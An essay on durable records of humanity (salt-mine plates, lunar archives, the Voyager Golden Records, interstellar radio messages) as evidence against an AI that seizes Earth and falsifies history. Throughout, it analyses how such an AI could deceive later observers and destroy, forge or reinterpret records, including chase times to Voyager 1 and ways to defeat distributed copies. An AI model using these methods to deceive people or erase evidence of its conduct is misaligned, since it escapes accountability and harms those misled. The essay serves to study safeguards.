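# Records of humanity made before advanced AI as a check on later rewriting of history

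## What is the proposal, and what would such a record have to do?

A pre-AI record is an account of humanity that people make and fix before any AI can alter it. Some are physical objects in one place, like ceramic plates in a salt mine or a metal library on the Moon. Others are radio or laser signals on their way to other stars, or ordinary computer files with many copies and a published proof of their age. The proposal is to use these records as a check on an AI that might come to control Earth and its archives, and later want others to believe a false account of what humans were like or of how it had treated them. That AI is the *reviser*, and whoever reads the record afterwards is the *future observer*. The hope is that the observer could use the record to detect the reviser's false account.

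### The scenario

1. An AI, or several acting together, gains control of Earth. It holds the libraries, the data centres and the networks between them, so it can delete or edit nearly anything that people have written down.
2. It does something to humans that others might hold against it. It might kill them, confine them, or take the land and energy they live on.
3. Much later it meets agents that it cannot simply overpower.
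4. These agents want to know how the AI behaves towards anyone weaker than itself, because one day they may be weaker. Its conduct towards humans is good evidence on the point, and they may trade with it, shun it or attack it accordingly.
5. The AI now has a motive to improve its past, and it owns the archives.

Any of these steps could fail. The AI may never meet anyone. The agents it meets may not care about humans, or may not believe what it tells them about itself. The proposal only requires the chain to be likely enough to justify the cost of a vault or a file.

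The lie could be that humans were few, savage, or already dying of a plague when the AI took over. A pre-AI record can directly contradict such claims about humans. It is much less useful against lies about the AI's own conduct, because it was closed before the AI acted, but some of those lies depend on lies about humans. The plague story, for example, fails if the record shows eight billion people in ordinary health. A live archive, which is kept out of easy reach and continues to receive new data, could also cover later events for as long as someone honest kept sending the data.

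The future observer could be a group of surviving humans who have lost their libraries, another AI, or a civilisation from beyond Earth. The humans might still speak a language descended from one in the record. An AI from Earth might have inherited a great deal of human text, quite possibly as altered by the reviser. A civilisation from beyond Earth would share little with the record's makers except physics and mathematics. Martin Kunze, whose Memory of Mankind project stores ceramic plates inside a mountain near Hallstatt in Austria, allows for readers from outside the solar system and for a new intelligent species on Earth, perhaps descended from raccoons, according to РБК-Україна's *Людство може зникнути без сліду*.

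Whether a record would expose a lie if an observer read it is a separate question from whether the record's existence would change what the AI says or does in the first place. A vault unknown to the AI might fully expose the AI's lies without having influenced what it said or did. A famous record might restrain the AI for centuries after the object had crumbled, as long as the AI was unsure whether the record had survived. But announcing a record to deter the AI may also reveal where to find it.

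### Where the parts come from

Archives meant to outlast a catastrophe already exist. Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations* describes one that a rocket carried to the Moon in 2024, with samples of 7,000 languages and all of Wikipedia on nickel. Builders of such archives have mostly worried about decay, solar storms and obsolete disk drives rather than deliberate tampering. The Arctic World Archive, a store of film in a disused mine on Svalbard, comes closer to the concern about rewriting history. Antena3.ro's *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica* (2026) presents it as an answer to a world in which memory depends on who controls the servers.

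Other people want to establish the age of old material before forgery becomes easy. Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026) announced proofs of age for 339 billion saved web pages, citing AI's growing ability to fabricate data and break into databases. The remaining part of the proposal is an argument about reputation, which holds that an agent expecting to deal with strangers has reason to care what they will learn about its past. None of these archives or timestamping projects sets out the whole proposal, from the takeover to the future observer.

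### What a reviser can do to a record

Suppose a ceramic plate carries a table of each country's population in 2026, and the reviser wants observers to believe that only a few million humans ever lived. It has five options.

- *Destroy.* It grinds the plate to dust.
- *Alter.* It scrapes three digits off every number and leaves the rest alone.
- *Replace.* It makes a new plate from the same clay, with a complete and consistent set of small numbers, and puts it on the same shelf. Altering may leave a seam, for instance a total that no longer matches its column. A good replacement has no seams.
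- *Bury among forgeries.* It leaves the plate where it is and scatters ten thousand similar plates with different figures.
- *Reinterpret.* It touches nothing, and tells the observer that the human word for "people" included livestock, or that the table comes from a novel, or that the plate is itself a fake.

That last trick is already known as the liar's dividend, when someone dismisses the evidence of a real photograph by calling it AI-generated. Starling Lab's *Preserving History in the Age of AI* treats it as a danger to the archives that photojournalists leave behind.

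### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A shipper closes a freight container with a numbered seal and sends the number ahead to the receiver. Anyone with cutters can open the container, but they can't repair the cut seal, and a replacement would have a different number, so the receiver can tell that someone has been inside. The seal makes the container *tamper-evident*, meaning that a change leaves a sign. A *tamper-proof* container is one that nobody can open, which is very hard to make if a thief has a planet's resources and unlimited time.

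For a computer file, the seal number is a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short number that a program computes from the file and that changes if the file changes at all. A freight thief who can rewrite the receiver's paperwork can enter the new seal's number and avoid detection. Likewise, a fingerprint is only as reliable as its anchor, a published copy of the fingerprint that the reviser cannot change. A seal also doesn't help if the thief takes the whole container. Tamper-evidence can reveal that a record was altered or replaced, but not that it was destroyed, unless the observer has a list of what should exist.

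### What a useful record needs

The record has to *survive* physically until someone finds it. It also has to *stay out of reach* of an adversary, which is a separate requirement because a salt mine that would survive an ice age can still be drilled into. It has to be *datable*, at least well enough for a reader to tell that it is older than the reviser's power, because otherwise the reader can't distinguish a true account from something the reviser wrote last week.

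The record also has to be understood. The oldest known drawing, a pattern of red triangles on a piece of rock from Blombos Cave in South Africa, has lasted 73,000 years, and nobody can say what it meant. Finally, the reader has to believe the record, and a reliable date doesn't prove that its contents are true. In *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction*, the programmer Todd says that if he had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming, he could have forged papers about its origin and given them real timestamps. People can likewise put false accounts into records made before advanced AI. Even an honest account is hard to verify if it is the only one. The Scientific American article repeats a story its writer heard on a tour in Lowell, Massachusetts, that a sign in an old gatehouse had told rescuers in the flood of 1936 exactly which pin to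 strike. Twenty-five years after the tour, the writer can find nothing else that confirms the story and doesn't know whether it is true.

An unreachable vault prevents a reviser from destroying, altering or replacing a record. The reviser can still bury the record among ten thousand forgeries kept elsewhere, and readers must then use the dates to identify the real one. Even a perfectly dated record can be reinterpreted. Because a record needs all five conditions together, modest doubts add up quickly. If each condition had, for illustration, an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three. That is a reason to make many records of different kinds, so that they don't all fail for the same cause.

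### The near-term version of the worry

A milder form of the problem could arise without a takeover. In *AI is Coming for the Past, too* (2024), Jacob Shapiro, who directs a research project on conflict, and Chris Mattmann, a data scientist at the University of Southern California, think that AI forgery threatens the past more than the present. They are fairly hopeful about current events, because new photographs and videos can carry a watermark, which is hidden information added when the file is created that lets others trace its origin, and people can learn to distrust whatever lacks one. But that habit makes all older material easier to doubt, since none of it has a watermark, and it gives forgers an opening to fake a compromising photograph of a dead politician, change a story in an old newspaper, or replace the name on a title deed.

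They grant that forgers have long used all these techniques, and they give precedents for most of them, but near-perfect fakes would become cheaper to make. Stalin had disloyal comrades executed and then had the photographs altered. In 1992 the government of newly independent Slovenia erased more than 18,000 people from the register of residents, and in many cases destroyed their papers, so that they lost homes and pensions. The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish conspiracy, first appeared in a Russian newspaper in 1903. Critics discredited it in 1921, but the Nazis still used it, and Hamas cited it in its covenant of 1988. The Zinoviev Letter, supposedly from the head of the Communist International, reached British voters through the *Daily Mail* four days before the election of 1924 and may have lost Labour the election. An official investigation did not call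 it a probable forgery until the 1990s. Exposing these two forgeries undid very little of their effect. A future observer with centuries to weigh the evidence would be better placed than a voter with four days, but the history of the *Protocols* suggests that time alone is not enough.

Shapiro and Mattmann want AI companies to store watermarked, dated copies of the digital media they have indexed, and to do it now, while originals can still be identified. The companies have already indexed a large share of the world's digital media to train their models. Anyone could then check a suspect document by comparing its fingerprint with the stored copy's. The copies need not be public, which avoids many of the copyright disputes that held back Google's book-scanning project. The companies also have a motive to keep them, since models degrade when they train on AI-generated text. The plan is a sensible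 defence against human forgers, but in the takeover scenario it leaves the master copy with the companies whose AI systems might rewrite history.

Salil Tripathi asked several historians about the general worry over AI and the rewriting of history for Index on Censorship's *History is being written by the AI victors* (2025). Peter Frankopan of Oxford was calm. He said that forgery in quantity is as old as writing, and that historians cope if they learn the right skills and ask the right questions. Romila Thapar, who works on ancient India, was more worried. She expects AI to bring "massive forging of many documents" and thinks that future historians will need training in verification technology. Even excavated objects might need photographs, marks and laboratory samples from the moment of discovery, at a cost that she considers absurd. Anirudh Kanisetti, a historian of medieval southern India,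 doubts that propagandists in his country need to doctor primary sources at all, because he thinks their audience has no interest in evidence.

Frankopan is right that historians have a craft for judging sources and that it often works. But it has also failed because of the sheer volume of a forgery. Hugh Trevor-Roper, an expert on Nazi Germany, accepted the fake Hitler diaries as genuine because there was so much material. Producing text in bulk is what AI does best, and it now costs almost nothing.

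### Fabricated history in 2025 and 2026

The clearest current test concerns the Holocaust. CBS News' *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day, concern over "AI slop"* (2026) reports that Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, told the news agency AFP that early AI-made images of Nazi camps appeared in spring 2025 and had become very frequent by the end of that year. She said some sites posted such content once a minute. On 13 January 2026, German memorials and archives published an open letter to the social media platforms, available in English as Stiftung Hamburger Gedenkstätten und Lernorte's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026). The signatories write that content farms want clicks and advertising money, while other producers want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. Jens-Christian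 Wagner, who directs the foundation behind the Buchenwald memorial, told AFP that some images show well-fed prisoners, which are meant to suggest that the camps weren't so bad.

Source criticism has caught many of these fakes. taz's *Protest gegen Fake-KZ-Bilder* reports that staff at the Sandbostel memorial recognised pictures of its liberation as false because they showed American soldiers, when the British had freed the camp. A viral picture showed a girl on a tricycle as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz, but NDTV's *Experts Warn Of Rising AI-Generated Holocaust Images Threatening History* notes that no record of such a girl exists. Forgers also altered a real photograph of Czesława Kwoka, a 14-year-old whom the Nazis murdered in Auschwitz, adding colour and removing the injuries from her face. In each case, an independent record that the forger could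 not alter exposed the fake: a military history, a register of names, the original print. Frankopan's reply therefore does not cover the takeover scenario, in which a reviser in control of every archive would also put American soldiers in the regimental histories and add Hannelore to the register.

Detecting a fake is also different from keeping it from readers. For *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Benjamin Possin (2026) collected 100 fabricated posts about the camps between June and August 2026, most of them for their connection with the Neuengamme camp. The platform had labelled only 34% of the posts, and only 16% of the videos, as AI-made. The sample was not random, so these figures describe only the posts he collected. The most common stories were hopeful ones about heroism, solidarity and liberation, so most of this material sentimentalizes the camps without denying them. Makhortykh (2026),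 in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, describes the same difficulty for memorials, which have more good information about the Holocaust than ever but struggle to get it to an audience. All this is fair evidence that easily made fakes can crowd out a sound record. It is weaker evidence about a determined reviser, who would be more patient than a content farm and make fewer errors in details such as uniforms.

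The signatories are most worried about real documents, which users increasingly question along with the fakes. Mansoor Ahmed-Rengers had predicted something similar for news archives in *To protect future newsrooms from AI fakery* (2023), an article promoting his company, OpenOrigins. He claimed that a few synthetic images could destroy trust in a whole archive, and that archives had 24 months to secure their holdings before fake photographs became undetectable. He was selling the remedy, and he overstated the case, since a negative with a known chain of owners is still evidence. The memorials' experience neither confirms nor refutes his forecast, because staff at Sandbostel judged the image by the soldiers' nationality rather than by visual flaws.

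Some memorials have nonetheless begun to do roughly what he advised. The German government is giving 100,000 euros and Google's charitable arm 300,000 to the Global Authentic Memory Initiative, according to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*. The scheme attaches a fingerprint, a timestamp and the institution's signature to each digitised document, and the first pilots ran at the Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials. That should help against content farms. But a reviser would control the memorials, their servers and their signing keys, and could sign false documents as easily as the curators signed the real ones. Only fingerprints and dates stored beyond its reach would still be evidence against its version.

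## Which stored records exist, and could an AI reach them?

Some records of humanity are on space probes, far from any server. In the early 1970s, NASA attached small metal plaques to Pioneer 10 and 11, which are on their way out of the solar system. According to Starlust, these plaques inspired the better-known Golden Record, a gold-plated copper disc of sounds and pictures from Earth. Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 have each carried a copy since 1977.

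Private foundations made several of the later records. The Long Now Foundation, a California non-profit that encourages people to think in thousands of years, produced the Rosetta Disk, a nickel disc with microscopic text in a thousand or more languages. The Arch Mission Foundation in Los Angeles puts libraries on other people's spacecraft. Its first library for the Moon crashed in 2019 with an Israeli lander, Beresheet. It also made the nickel archive that reached the Moon in 2024 on the American lander Odysseus. Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library* describes both archives because both contain its language data. A French-led team hopes to send Sanctuary on the Moon, a set of engraved sapphire discs, in 2027, according to Ma Grande Taille's *In 2027, a space project aims to archive human history*. In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, Turchin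 and Denkenberger (2018), two researchers on human extinction, survey the older projects, including the ceramic plates at Hallstatt and the film on Svalbard, before proposing their own archive.

| Record | Place | Date | Medium | Content | Claimed lifetime | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer plaques | Pioneer 10 and 11 | 1972 and 1973 | Engraved metal | One drawing, the same on both | Open-ended | Probes silent and still receding |
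| Golden Records | Voyager 1 and 2 | 1977 | Gold-plated copper in an aluminium case | About 115 images, greetings in 55 languages, 90 minutes of music | Billions of years | Both in interstellar space |
| Rosetta Disk | Comet 67P, with other copies on Earth | Launched 2004 | Nickel | Tens of thousands of pages | 10,000 years on Earth | At the comet since 2014 |
| Memory of Mankind | Salt mine at Hallstatt, Austria | Since 2012 | Ceramic plates | Up to 5 million characters a plate | 1 million years | In place |
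| Arctic World Archive | Disused mine on Svalbard | Since 2017 | Film | Deposits from 35 countries | 500 to 1,000 years | In use |
| Lunar Library on Beresheet | Moon, near Mare Serenitatis | 2019 | Nickel layers with resin | Over 20,000 pages of tiny print, 200 GB of digital data | Billions of years | Crashed at over 3,000 km/h; condition unknown |
| Archive on Odysseus | Moon, Malapert A crater | 22 February 2024 | Nickel | Wikipedia, languages, art, music | Billions of years | Landed intact |
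| Sanctuary on the Moon | Moon | Planned for 2027 | 24 sapphire discs, 10 cm wide and 1 mm thick | Several billion pixels a disc | Millions of years | Still on Earth |

The list could also include some smaller objects in space. The satellite LAGEOS, in orbit since 1976, carries a plaque designed by the astronomer Carl Sagan and should fall back to Earth in about 8.4 million years. The communications satellite EchoStar 16, launched in 2012, carries an artist's disc of 100 images. In 2018 Arch Mission put Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels in the glove compartment of the Tesla that SpaceX sent around the Sun. Those three novels are fiction about a galactic empire, so they might do more harm than good as evidence about human history.

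### How long the materials last

Most of these lifetimes come from the makers, and some describe only the material, although a record's location must last too. Arch Mission Foundation's *The Billion Year Archive* puts the durability of the quartz disc in the Tesla at 14 billion years, but gives only 30 million years as the minimum time the car will orbit the Sun. If the car then hits a planet, the disc could be lost long before its material would decay. The Rosetta Disk is made of tough nickel, but Turchin and Denkenberger think that a comet is too unstable to keep anything for millions of years, and that a visitor would struggle to find the disc there anyway.

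Estimates that a material will last a very long time usually come from heating it. Chemical decay speeds up fairly predictably with temperature, so an engineer can bake a sample, measure the damage and extrapolate to storage conditions. Heat tests on discs of tungsten in silicon nitride suggested that they would last at least a million years at room temperature. The inventors of a method for writing inside quartz with a laser claimed that a coin-sized piece could hold 360 terabytes for 13 billion years at 190°C, though by 2018 they had written only a short text. Such tests cover slow chemical change but not the risk that a meteorite or a person will smash the material.

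The densest media also need the most equipment to read. An M-disc, a commercial disc costing about $20, holds 100 GB and should last 1,000 years, but reading it takes a Blu-ray drive, which will decay much sooner. The Beresheet library was a compromise, with digital data beneath four layers of tiny print that a reader only has to magnify. Arch Mission's figure of 30 million pages for that library must include the digital data, since the print layers hold little more than 20,000 pages.

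Dust between the stars slowly wears away the Golden Records on the two Voyager probes. The Spacewriter's *Messaging the Cosmos* (2021) describes independent calculations of their survival that Nick Oberg, then a graduate student, presented at an astronomers' meeting. Felton (2025), in *Voyager Will Reach A Hypothetical Region In 300 Years*, cites a 2020 paper's estimate that after 5 billion years the outward side of Voyager 1's record has about a 99% chance of being unreadable, against about 20% for Voyager 2's. The sides that face the spacecraft will probably survive on both. Gorman (2022), in *After 45 years, the 5-billion-year legacy of the Voyager 2 interstellar probe*, instead expects Voyager 2 to erode faster than Voyager 1, but agrees that Voyager 2's record should still be partly legible after 5 billion years.

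Collisions are a minor danger to the Voyagers. A person is 100,000 times more likely to win the lottery than either Voyager is to hit a comet on the way out, according to Astronomy's *Will Voyager 1 and Voyager 2 be damaged* (2025). *Future stellar flybys of the Voyager and Pioneer spacecraft* (Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia, 2019) gives a timescale of 10^20 years for hitting a star, several billion times the present age of the universe.

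### What wears away a record on the Moon

On Earth, weather and crustal movement eventually destroy nearly everything. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, repeat an estimate that nobody is likely to find artefacts more than 4 million years old. The Moon has no weather or moving plates, and Shackleton crater at its south pole has survived some three billion years with little damage.

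But the lunar surface erodes. Dust-sized meteorites remove at least 0.2 to 0.4 mm of it every million years, and Turchin and Denkenberger also use a higher rate of 1 mm. At those rates, a bare disc 1 mm thick would disappear in one to five million years if it were no tougher than lunar soil. Sapphire is much tougher, and the Sanctuary discs will have a container. Still, the engraving on a disc would erode before the rest of it because it is on the surface.

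Larger stones are rarer but do far more damage. Turchin and Denkenberger start from an estimate that 210,000 bodies of about 1 kg hit the Earth each year, and assume a similar rate per square kilometre on the Moon. At that rate, one would hit a plot 10 metres square about once every 25 million years, with the energy of roughly 100 kg of TNT. Over 100 million years, the plot would take four hits on average, with about a 2% chance of none. They expect small impacts to destroy any lander on the surface within about 10 million years. On their figures, the Odysseus archive would last far less than a billion years, unless the nickel survives the lander's destruction.

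The effects of heat and radiation are less certain. The temperature on the Moon's surface swings between extremes from day to night, which strains any object made of layers that expand at different rates. Half a metre below the surface at the equator, the temperature stays at about −20°C. Cosmic rays also reach the surface. In Scientific American's *DNA-Coded "Lunar Library" Aims to Preserve Civilization for Millennia*, Arch Mission co-founder Nova Spivack said his team still had to test how data stored in DNA would cope with heat and radiation.

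*How much trash is on the moon?* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that more than 140 missions have gone to the Moon since 1959 and left about 187 tonnes of debris. Operators increasingly choose to dispose of old orbiters and rocket stages by crashing them there. *Moon Heritage* (David, 2026) reports that a SpaceX upper stage hit the surface in August 2026 and that heritage specialists are now discussing guidelines. The Moon's surface covers 38 million square kilometres, so a stray rocket stage is unlikely to hit one particular disc. The traffic matters more because it makes reaching the Moon routine. NASA wants up to 30 robotic landings from 2027, according to Autonomy Global's *NASA’s Moon Base No Longer Science Fiction*, and an AI that took over Earth would inherit the landers and the factories that build them.

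### Burial under a marker

Turchin and Denkenberger designed their archive for readers who appear on Earth after humans have died out. They think a new civilisation might arise in about 10,000 years if some humans survive the catastrophe, and underground stores on Earth would be good enough for that. If intelligence has to evolve again from another animal, they guess it would take about 100 million years, so they would put the archive on the Moon. They want the new species to bring humans back, so the archive would hold human DNA and a large sample of culture, at least 100 GB in all.

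Burial would protect a record from most of the dangers on the lunar surface. At the higher erosion rate, 100 million years would remove about 10 cm of soil, so a metre of cover leaves a good margin. One or two metres would also block most of the radiation and even out the temperature, and a small, tough disc at that depth should survive the shock of a 1 kg stone landing nearby. The depth is feasible, since the Soviet probe Luna 24 drilled two metres into the soil. Frozen tissue would need a polar crater that stays below −196°C, but data alone could go near the equator. The cheapest option is to put a 20-gram disc inside a lander's leg or down a hole that a science mission has already drilled. At the £1.2 million per kilogram that one company quoted, delivery would cost about £24,000. The proposers admit that a single disc of this kind would most likely be lost.

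That is why they want a marker, which they call the most important part of the message. They want readers to find the archive early, while its warnings about extinction can still help. Their main idea is to crash a series of objects into the Moon so that the craters form a clearly artificial figure with the archive at its centre. A two-tonne rocket stage made a crater 20 metres wide in an earlier NASA experiment, but a crater would have to be about 500 metres wide to be visible from Earth through a one-metre telescope. Making one that size would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile of many thousands of tonnes. Craters of 5 to 10 metres are affordable, but readers would probably not notice them until they had spacecraft. The alternatives include strips of foil that reflect radar and walls of stones that cast long shadows at sunset.

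In the takeover scenario, the marker is a serious weakness. A reviser would see it as easily as anyone else, and would see it first because the reviser is already there when the observer arrives. The reviser could dig up the archive and flatten the craters. Or it could leave the craters and bury a false archive under them, and then the marker would lead observers to the forgery and make it look authentic.

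Turchin and Denkenberger list dangerous AI among the catastrophes that might end humanity, but they argue that if a new civilisation can arise on Earth at all, the disaster was probably a low-technology one that struck before humans had built a powerful AI. They therefore assume that the future readers of their records will live on a planet with no AI that could rewrite them. That is a fair assumption for their purpose, but it means that their choice of burial suits the takeover scenario much better than their marker does.

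### Catching Voyager 1

Voyager 1 is further from Earth than any other human-made object. On 18 November 2026 it was 25.9 billion km away, a distance that light takes a full day to cover, as NASA's *Mission Status* (2026) had calculated in advance. It recedes at 61,155 km/h, according to NASA, or about 17 km/s. A pursuer closes the gap at the difference between the two speeds:

catch-up time = distance ÷ (pursuer's speed − Voyager's speed)

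A pursuer at 100 km/s gains 83 km every second, so it would close a gap of 25.9 billion km in 312 million seconds, or just under 10 years. At 1% of the speed of light, about 3,000 km/s, the chase would take about 100 days.

Nobody has built either craft, but the slower one is close to existing plans. Centauri Dreams (2024) describes proposals by the aerospace designer Ralph McNutt for a probe that would travel 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun in under 50 years, an average of about 95 km/s. According to the same article, 1% of light speed is far beyond present means. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) argues that a sail weighing a few grams per square metre could one day reach that speed, propelled by starlight.

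An AI with other things to do might not set out for centuries, and Voyager 1 gains 540 million km every year. The head start helps less than one might expect:

| Pursuer's speed | Leaves now | Leaves in 100 years | Leaves in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/s | 270 years | 840 years | 5,900 years |
| 100 km/s | 10 years | 30 years | 215 years |
| 1% of light speed | 100 days | 310 days | 6 years |

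These calculations assume that both speeds are constant. For the pursuer at 100 km/s, each year of delay adds only about 75 days to the chase. The top row shows the probe's protection against present technology. Voyager 1 is the fastest craft leaving the solar system, and a pursuer at 17 km/s or less would never catch it. The probe is therefore protected until someone builds a much faster engine, which would remove almost all of that protection at once.

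The pursuer also has to find a dark object a few metres across. For now it could follow the probe's radio signal. The probe has sent no scientific data since 14 November 2026, but its carrier signal, the plain radio tone that normally conveys the data, still reaches Earth. Both Voyagers should run out of power in the 2030s. After that, a pursuer would have to work from old tracking data, which are very good. Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia had to allow for errors in the positions of the stars, but found the errors in the spacecraft's paths small enough to ignore. They list each probe's final direction to a ten-thousandth of a degree. At Voyager 1's present distance, an angle that small covers about 45,000 km, or three and a half times the width of the Earth. The pursuer could search that patch with its own instruments as it approached.

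Destroying the Golden Record would be easier than changing it, so a replaced record is less likely than a missing one. The pursuer only has to hit the probe to wreck it, since at 1% of light speed a single kilogram carries the energy of about 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The pursuer would have to travel alongside the probe to scratch out part of the record or swap it for another, which means carrying fuel to shed nearly all the speed it has gained. Slowing down would be even harder for the starlight sail, because it would brake partly on the light of a star at its destination, and Voyager 1 is nowhere near one. Among the stars that Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia could track, none comes within three light-years of Voyager 1 for about 44,000 years.

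The other three probes are easier targets. Voyager 2 is slower and will not reach one light-day from Earth until November 2035, according to NASA. Pioneer 10 and 11 are even slower, at 11.3 and 10.4 km/s.

### Hard to reach or hard to find

The vaults on Earth are easy to find and reach. Memory of Mankind hands out tokens with a map to its salt mine so that people in the distant future can find it. The best shelter on Earth may be Onkalo, a Finnish repository for nuclear waste 420 metres down in granite, where Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a few discs could be stored. Its builders expect it to withstand the weight of a glacier for at least 100,000 years. But an AI could drill into it, as it could into the salt mine.

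Every record in space is harder to reach than Onkalo, but nearly all are just as easy to find, because launches leave plans, tracking data and press releases, all of which would be in the archives that the reviser controls. The exact position of the Beresheet wreckage may be uncertain, but a search party would know which lunar plain it is on.

A disc with no recorded position would be harder to find. Suppose one lies a metre deep somewhere on the Moon, and the reviser knows only that it exists. A rover that could scan one square metre of ground every second would need 1.2 million years to cover the surface, and a million of them would need just over one year. The search would be impractical for an AI that had to fly every rover up from Earth, but one that built factories on the Moon might do it while looking for ore.

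Mining could destroy records even if nobody is looking for them. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest storing records on metal asteroids such as 16 Psyche, which are very durable, partly because a civilisation that mines asteroids would probably find a message there. An expanding AI would also have a use for the metal, and would probably arrive first. Turchin and Denkenberger rate Mars lower because its moon Phobos should crash into it in 30 to 50 million years.

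People can also hide records on Earth. Anyone who knows where a ceramic plate is buried under a forest floor can dig it up with a spade, but if the location isn't written down, the reviser would have to search 150 million square kilometres of land. Such a plate might be safer than the Golden Record from an AI that can travel in space. It would also be much harder for an honest observer to find.

### Many copies and one list

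Arch Mission's answer to all these dangers is to make many copies. Spivack told Scientific American that with enough of them in enough places the foundation could "statistically guarantee" that the data would survive for billions of years. The reasoning goes like this. If each copy has a chance *s* of surviving, it has a chance 1 − *s* of being lost. If the copies meet their fates independently, the chance of losing all *n* of them is (1 − *s*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one survives is

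1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

Even if each copy of a record is unlikely to survive, enough copies make it likely that at least one will. If each copy has a 10% chance, ten copies give a 65% chance that at least one survives, and 44 copies give 99%. With only a 1% chance each, reaching 99% takes 459 copies.

Keeping copies in several places works well against accidents. Arch Mission has tried to land libraries on the Moon three times. Beresheet crashed, Peregrine leaked propellant and burned up over the Pacific in January 2024, and Odysseus landed. One failure did not cause the next, so trying again was sensible. Likewise, a meteorite that hits one crater does not affect a disc in another.

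A reviser with a list of where copies are kept could destroy them all, so their chances of survival are not independent. As an illustration, suppose there is a 90% chance that the reviser gets the list and destroys every copy on it, and that otherwise each copy has a separate 10% chance of surviving. With 44 copies, the chance that at least one survives is about 10%, compared with 99% if there were no list. Even a thousand listed copies would not raise it above 10%. Adding one unlisted copy with its own 30% chance of surviving would raise the total to 37%. Whatever the figures, the chance that any listed copy survives can't exceed the chance that the reviser fails to get the list or to destroy everything on it.

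Spivack has seen part of this problem. The Long Now Foundation reports that he wants so many sites that no single party is likely to find or control them all. Yet the Arch Mission Foundation lists its missions on its website, down to the glove compartment that holds one of the libraries. Publishing this brings in donors and helps friendly readers find the libraries, but it leaves the copies already in space protected mostly by distance and very little by secrecy.

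### Which reviser could remove what

A weak reviser, one that controls Earth but cannot launch anything, could empty Hallstatt and Svalbard within days and collect any Rosetta Disks whose owners are on file. Records on the Moon and beyond would be safe from it, as would plates on Earth that no document mentions, so the records would do reasonably well while it stayed on the ground. But it seems to have little reason to stay there, since it would already have the rocket factories and may need only a few years to become spacefaring.

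With rockets like today's, an AI could reach everything in the table except the four probes leaving the solar system. It could send a lander to fetch the Odysseus archive, or crash a spent rocket stage into the site. The comet is harder to reach, but the European Space Agency got there in ten years with 1990s technology. Of the four probes, Voyager 1 would be the safest.

A reviser that could fly at 100 km/s could catch Voyager 1 in about a decade and reach every other record in the table. The Golden Records are vulnerable because anything slower than light can in principle be overtaken by something faster that leaves later. The reviser might decide that a disc of greetings and music was too vague to be worth the trip. But if it wanted to destroy the records and had a century before it met anyone, there is no good reason to expect any of them to survive. Unlisted plates and discs would have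 the best chance, though the more thoroughly it searched the ground, the smaller that chance would be.

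## Would messages sent to other stars be out of its reach?

A fast enough craft could overtake the Golden Records, but nothing can overtake a radio or laser signal, because both travel at the speed of light. On 31 May 2025 the European Space Agency sent a live performance of *The Blue Danube* into space from a 35-metre dish in Spain. According to ESA (2025), the waltz took 23 hours and 3 minutes to pass Voyager 1, which had been flying for almost 48 years.

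Suppose people send a true account of humanity towards a star *d* light-years away, and the reviser sends a false one from Earth *T* years later. Counting from the day the true account leaves:

true account arrives after *d* years

false account arrives after *T* + *d* years

If the true account is sent a time *T* before the false one, it arrives *T* earlier at any distance. With a head start of ten years, it reaches both a star 12 light-years away and the Andromeda galaxy ten years before the false account. A more powerful transmitter would make the false account's signal stronger, but the signal wouldn't travel any faster.

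The reviser can't delete or edit the first signal on its way either, because nothing can catch up with a signal travelling at the speed of light. A signal sent before the takeover therefore stays out of the reviser's reach permanently, while vaults and probes only delay it. But the signal is useful only if someone receives it. The message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974 is now a train of radio waves about 50 million km long. It passes a listener in less than three minutes and leaves nothing behind for a later visitor to find.

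### What people have sent so far

A group led by the astronomer Frank Drake created the Arecibo message, a picture made of 1,679 dots, each either on or off. That number is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, so there are very few ways to arrange the dots in a rectangle. Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI. Part IV* lists the contents, which include a stick figure, the structure of DNA, a map of the solar system and the number of people on Earth.

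Zaitsev's *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* gives figures for this message and for three later ones he helped send from a radar near Evpatoria in Crimea. These four messages appear below with three others.

| Message | Sent | Target | Distance in light-years | Size or content | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 16 November 1974 | Star cluster M13 | About 24,000 | 1,679 bits | About the year 25974 |
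| Message to Altair | 15 August 1983 | Altair | 16.7 | 13 pictures | 2000 |
| Cosmic Call 1 | May to July 1999 | 4 stars | 52 to 71 | 370,967 bits | 2051 to 2069 |
| Teen Age Message | August and September 2001 | 6 stars | 46 to 69 | 648,220 bits, plus music | 2047 to 2070 |
| Cosmic Call 2 | 6 July 2003 | 5 stars | 33 to 46 | New version of Cosmic Call 1 | 2036 to 2049 |
| Sónar Calling GJ273b | 16 to 18 October 2017 | Planet GJ 273b | 12.4 | Music and mathematics lessons | 2030 |
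| *The Blue Danube* | 31 May 2025 | No star announced | – | One waltz | Passed Voyager 1 within a day |

Scientific American's *Interstellar Message Beamed to Nearby Exoplanet* reports that the 2017 message went to a planet that might support life. According to GeekWire, the senders used a 32-metre dish at Tromsø in Norway, with a peak power of 2 megawatts. Another message, Beacon in the Galaxy, would contain about 204,000 bits, but its designers have no immediate plans to send it, according to Superinteressante's *A nova mensagem que cientistas querem enviar ao espaço*.

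These messages are greetings rather than histories. Even the Teen Age Message's 648,220 bits are only 81 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photograph. But the Arecibo picture gives the population of Earth, which was already in the billions in 1974, so it contradicts the lie that only a few million humans ever lived. Both Cosmic Calls included that picture, according to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part IV*. So from 2036 onwards, that lie could be disproved in places the signals reach, if anyone lives there, picks up the signal and can decode it.

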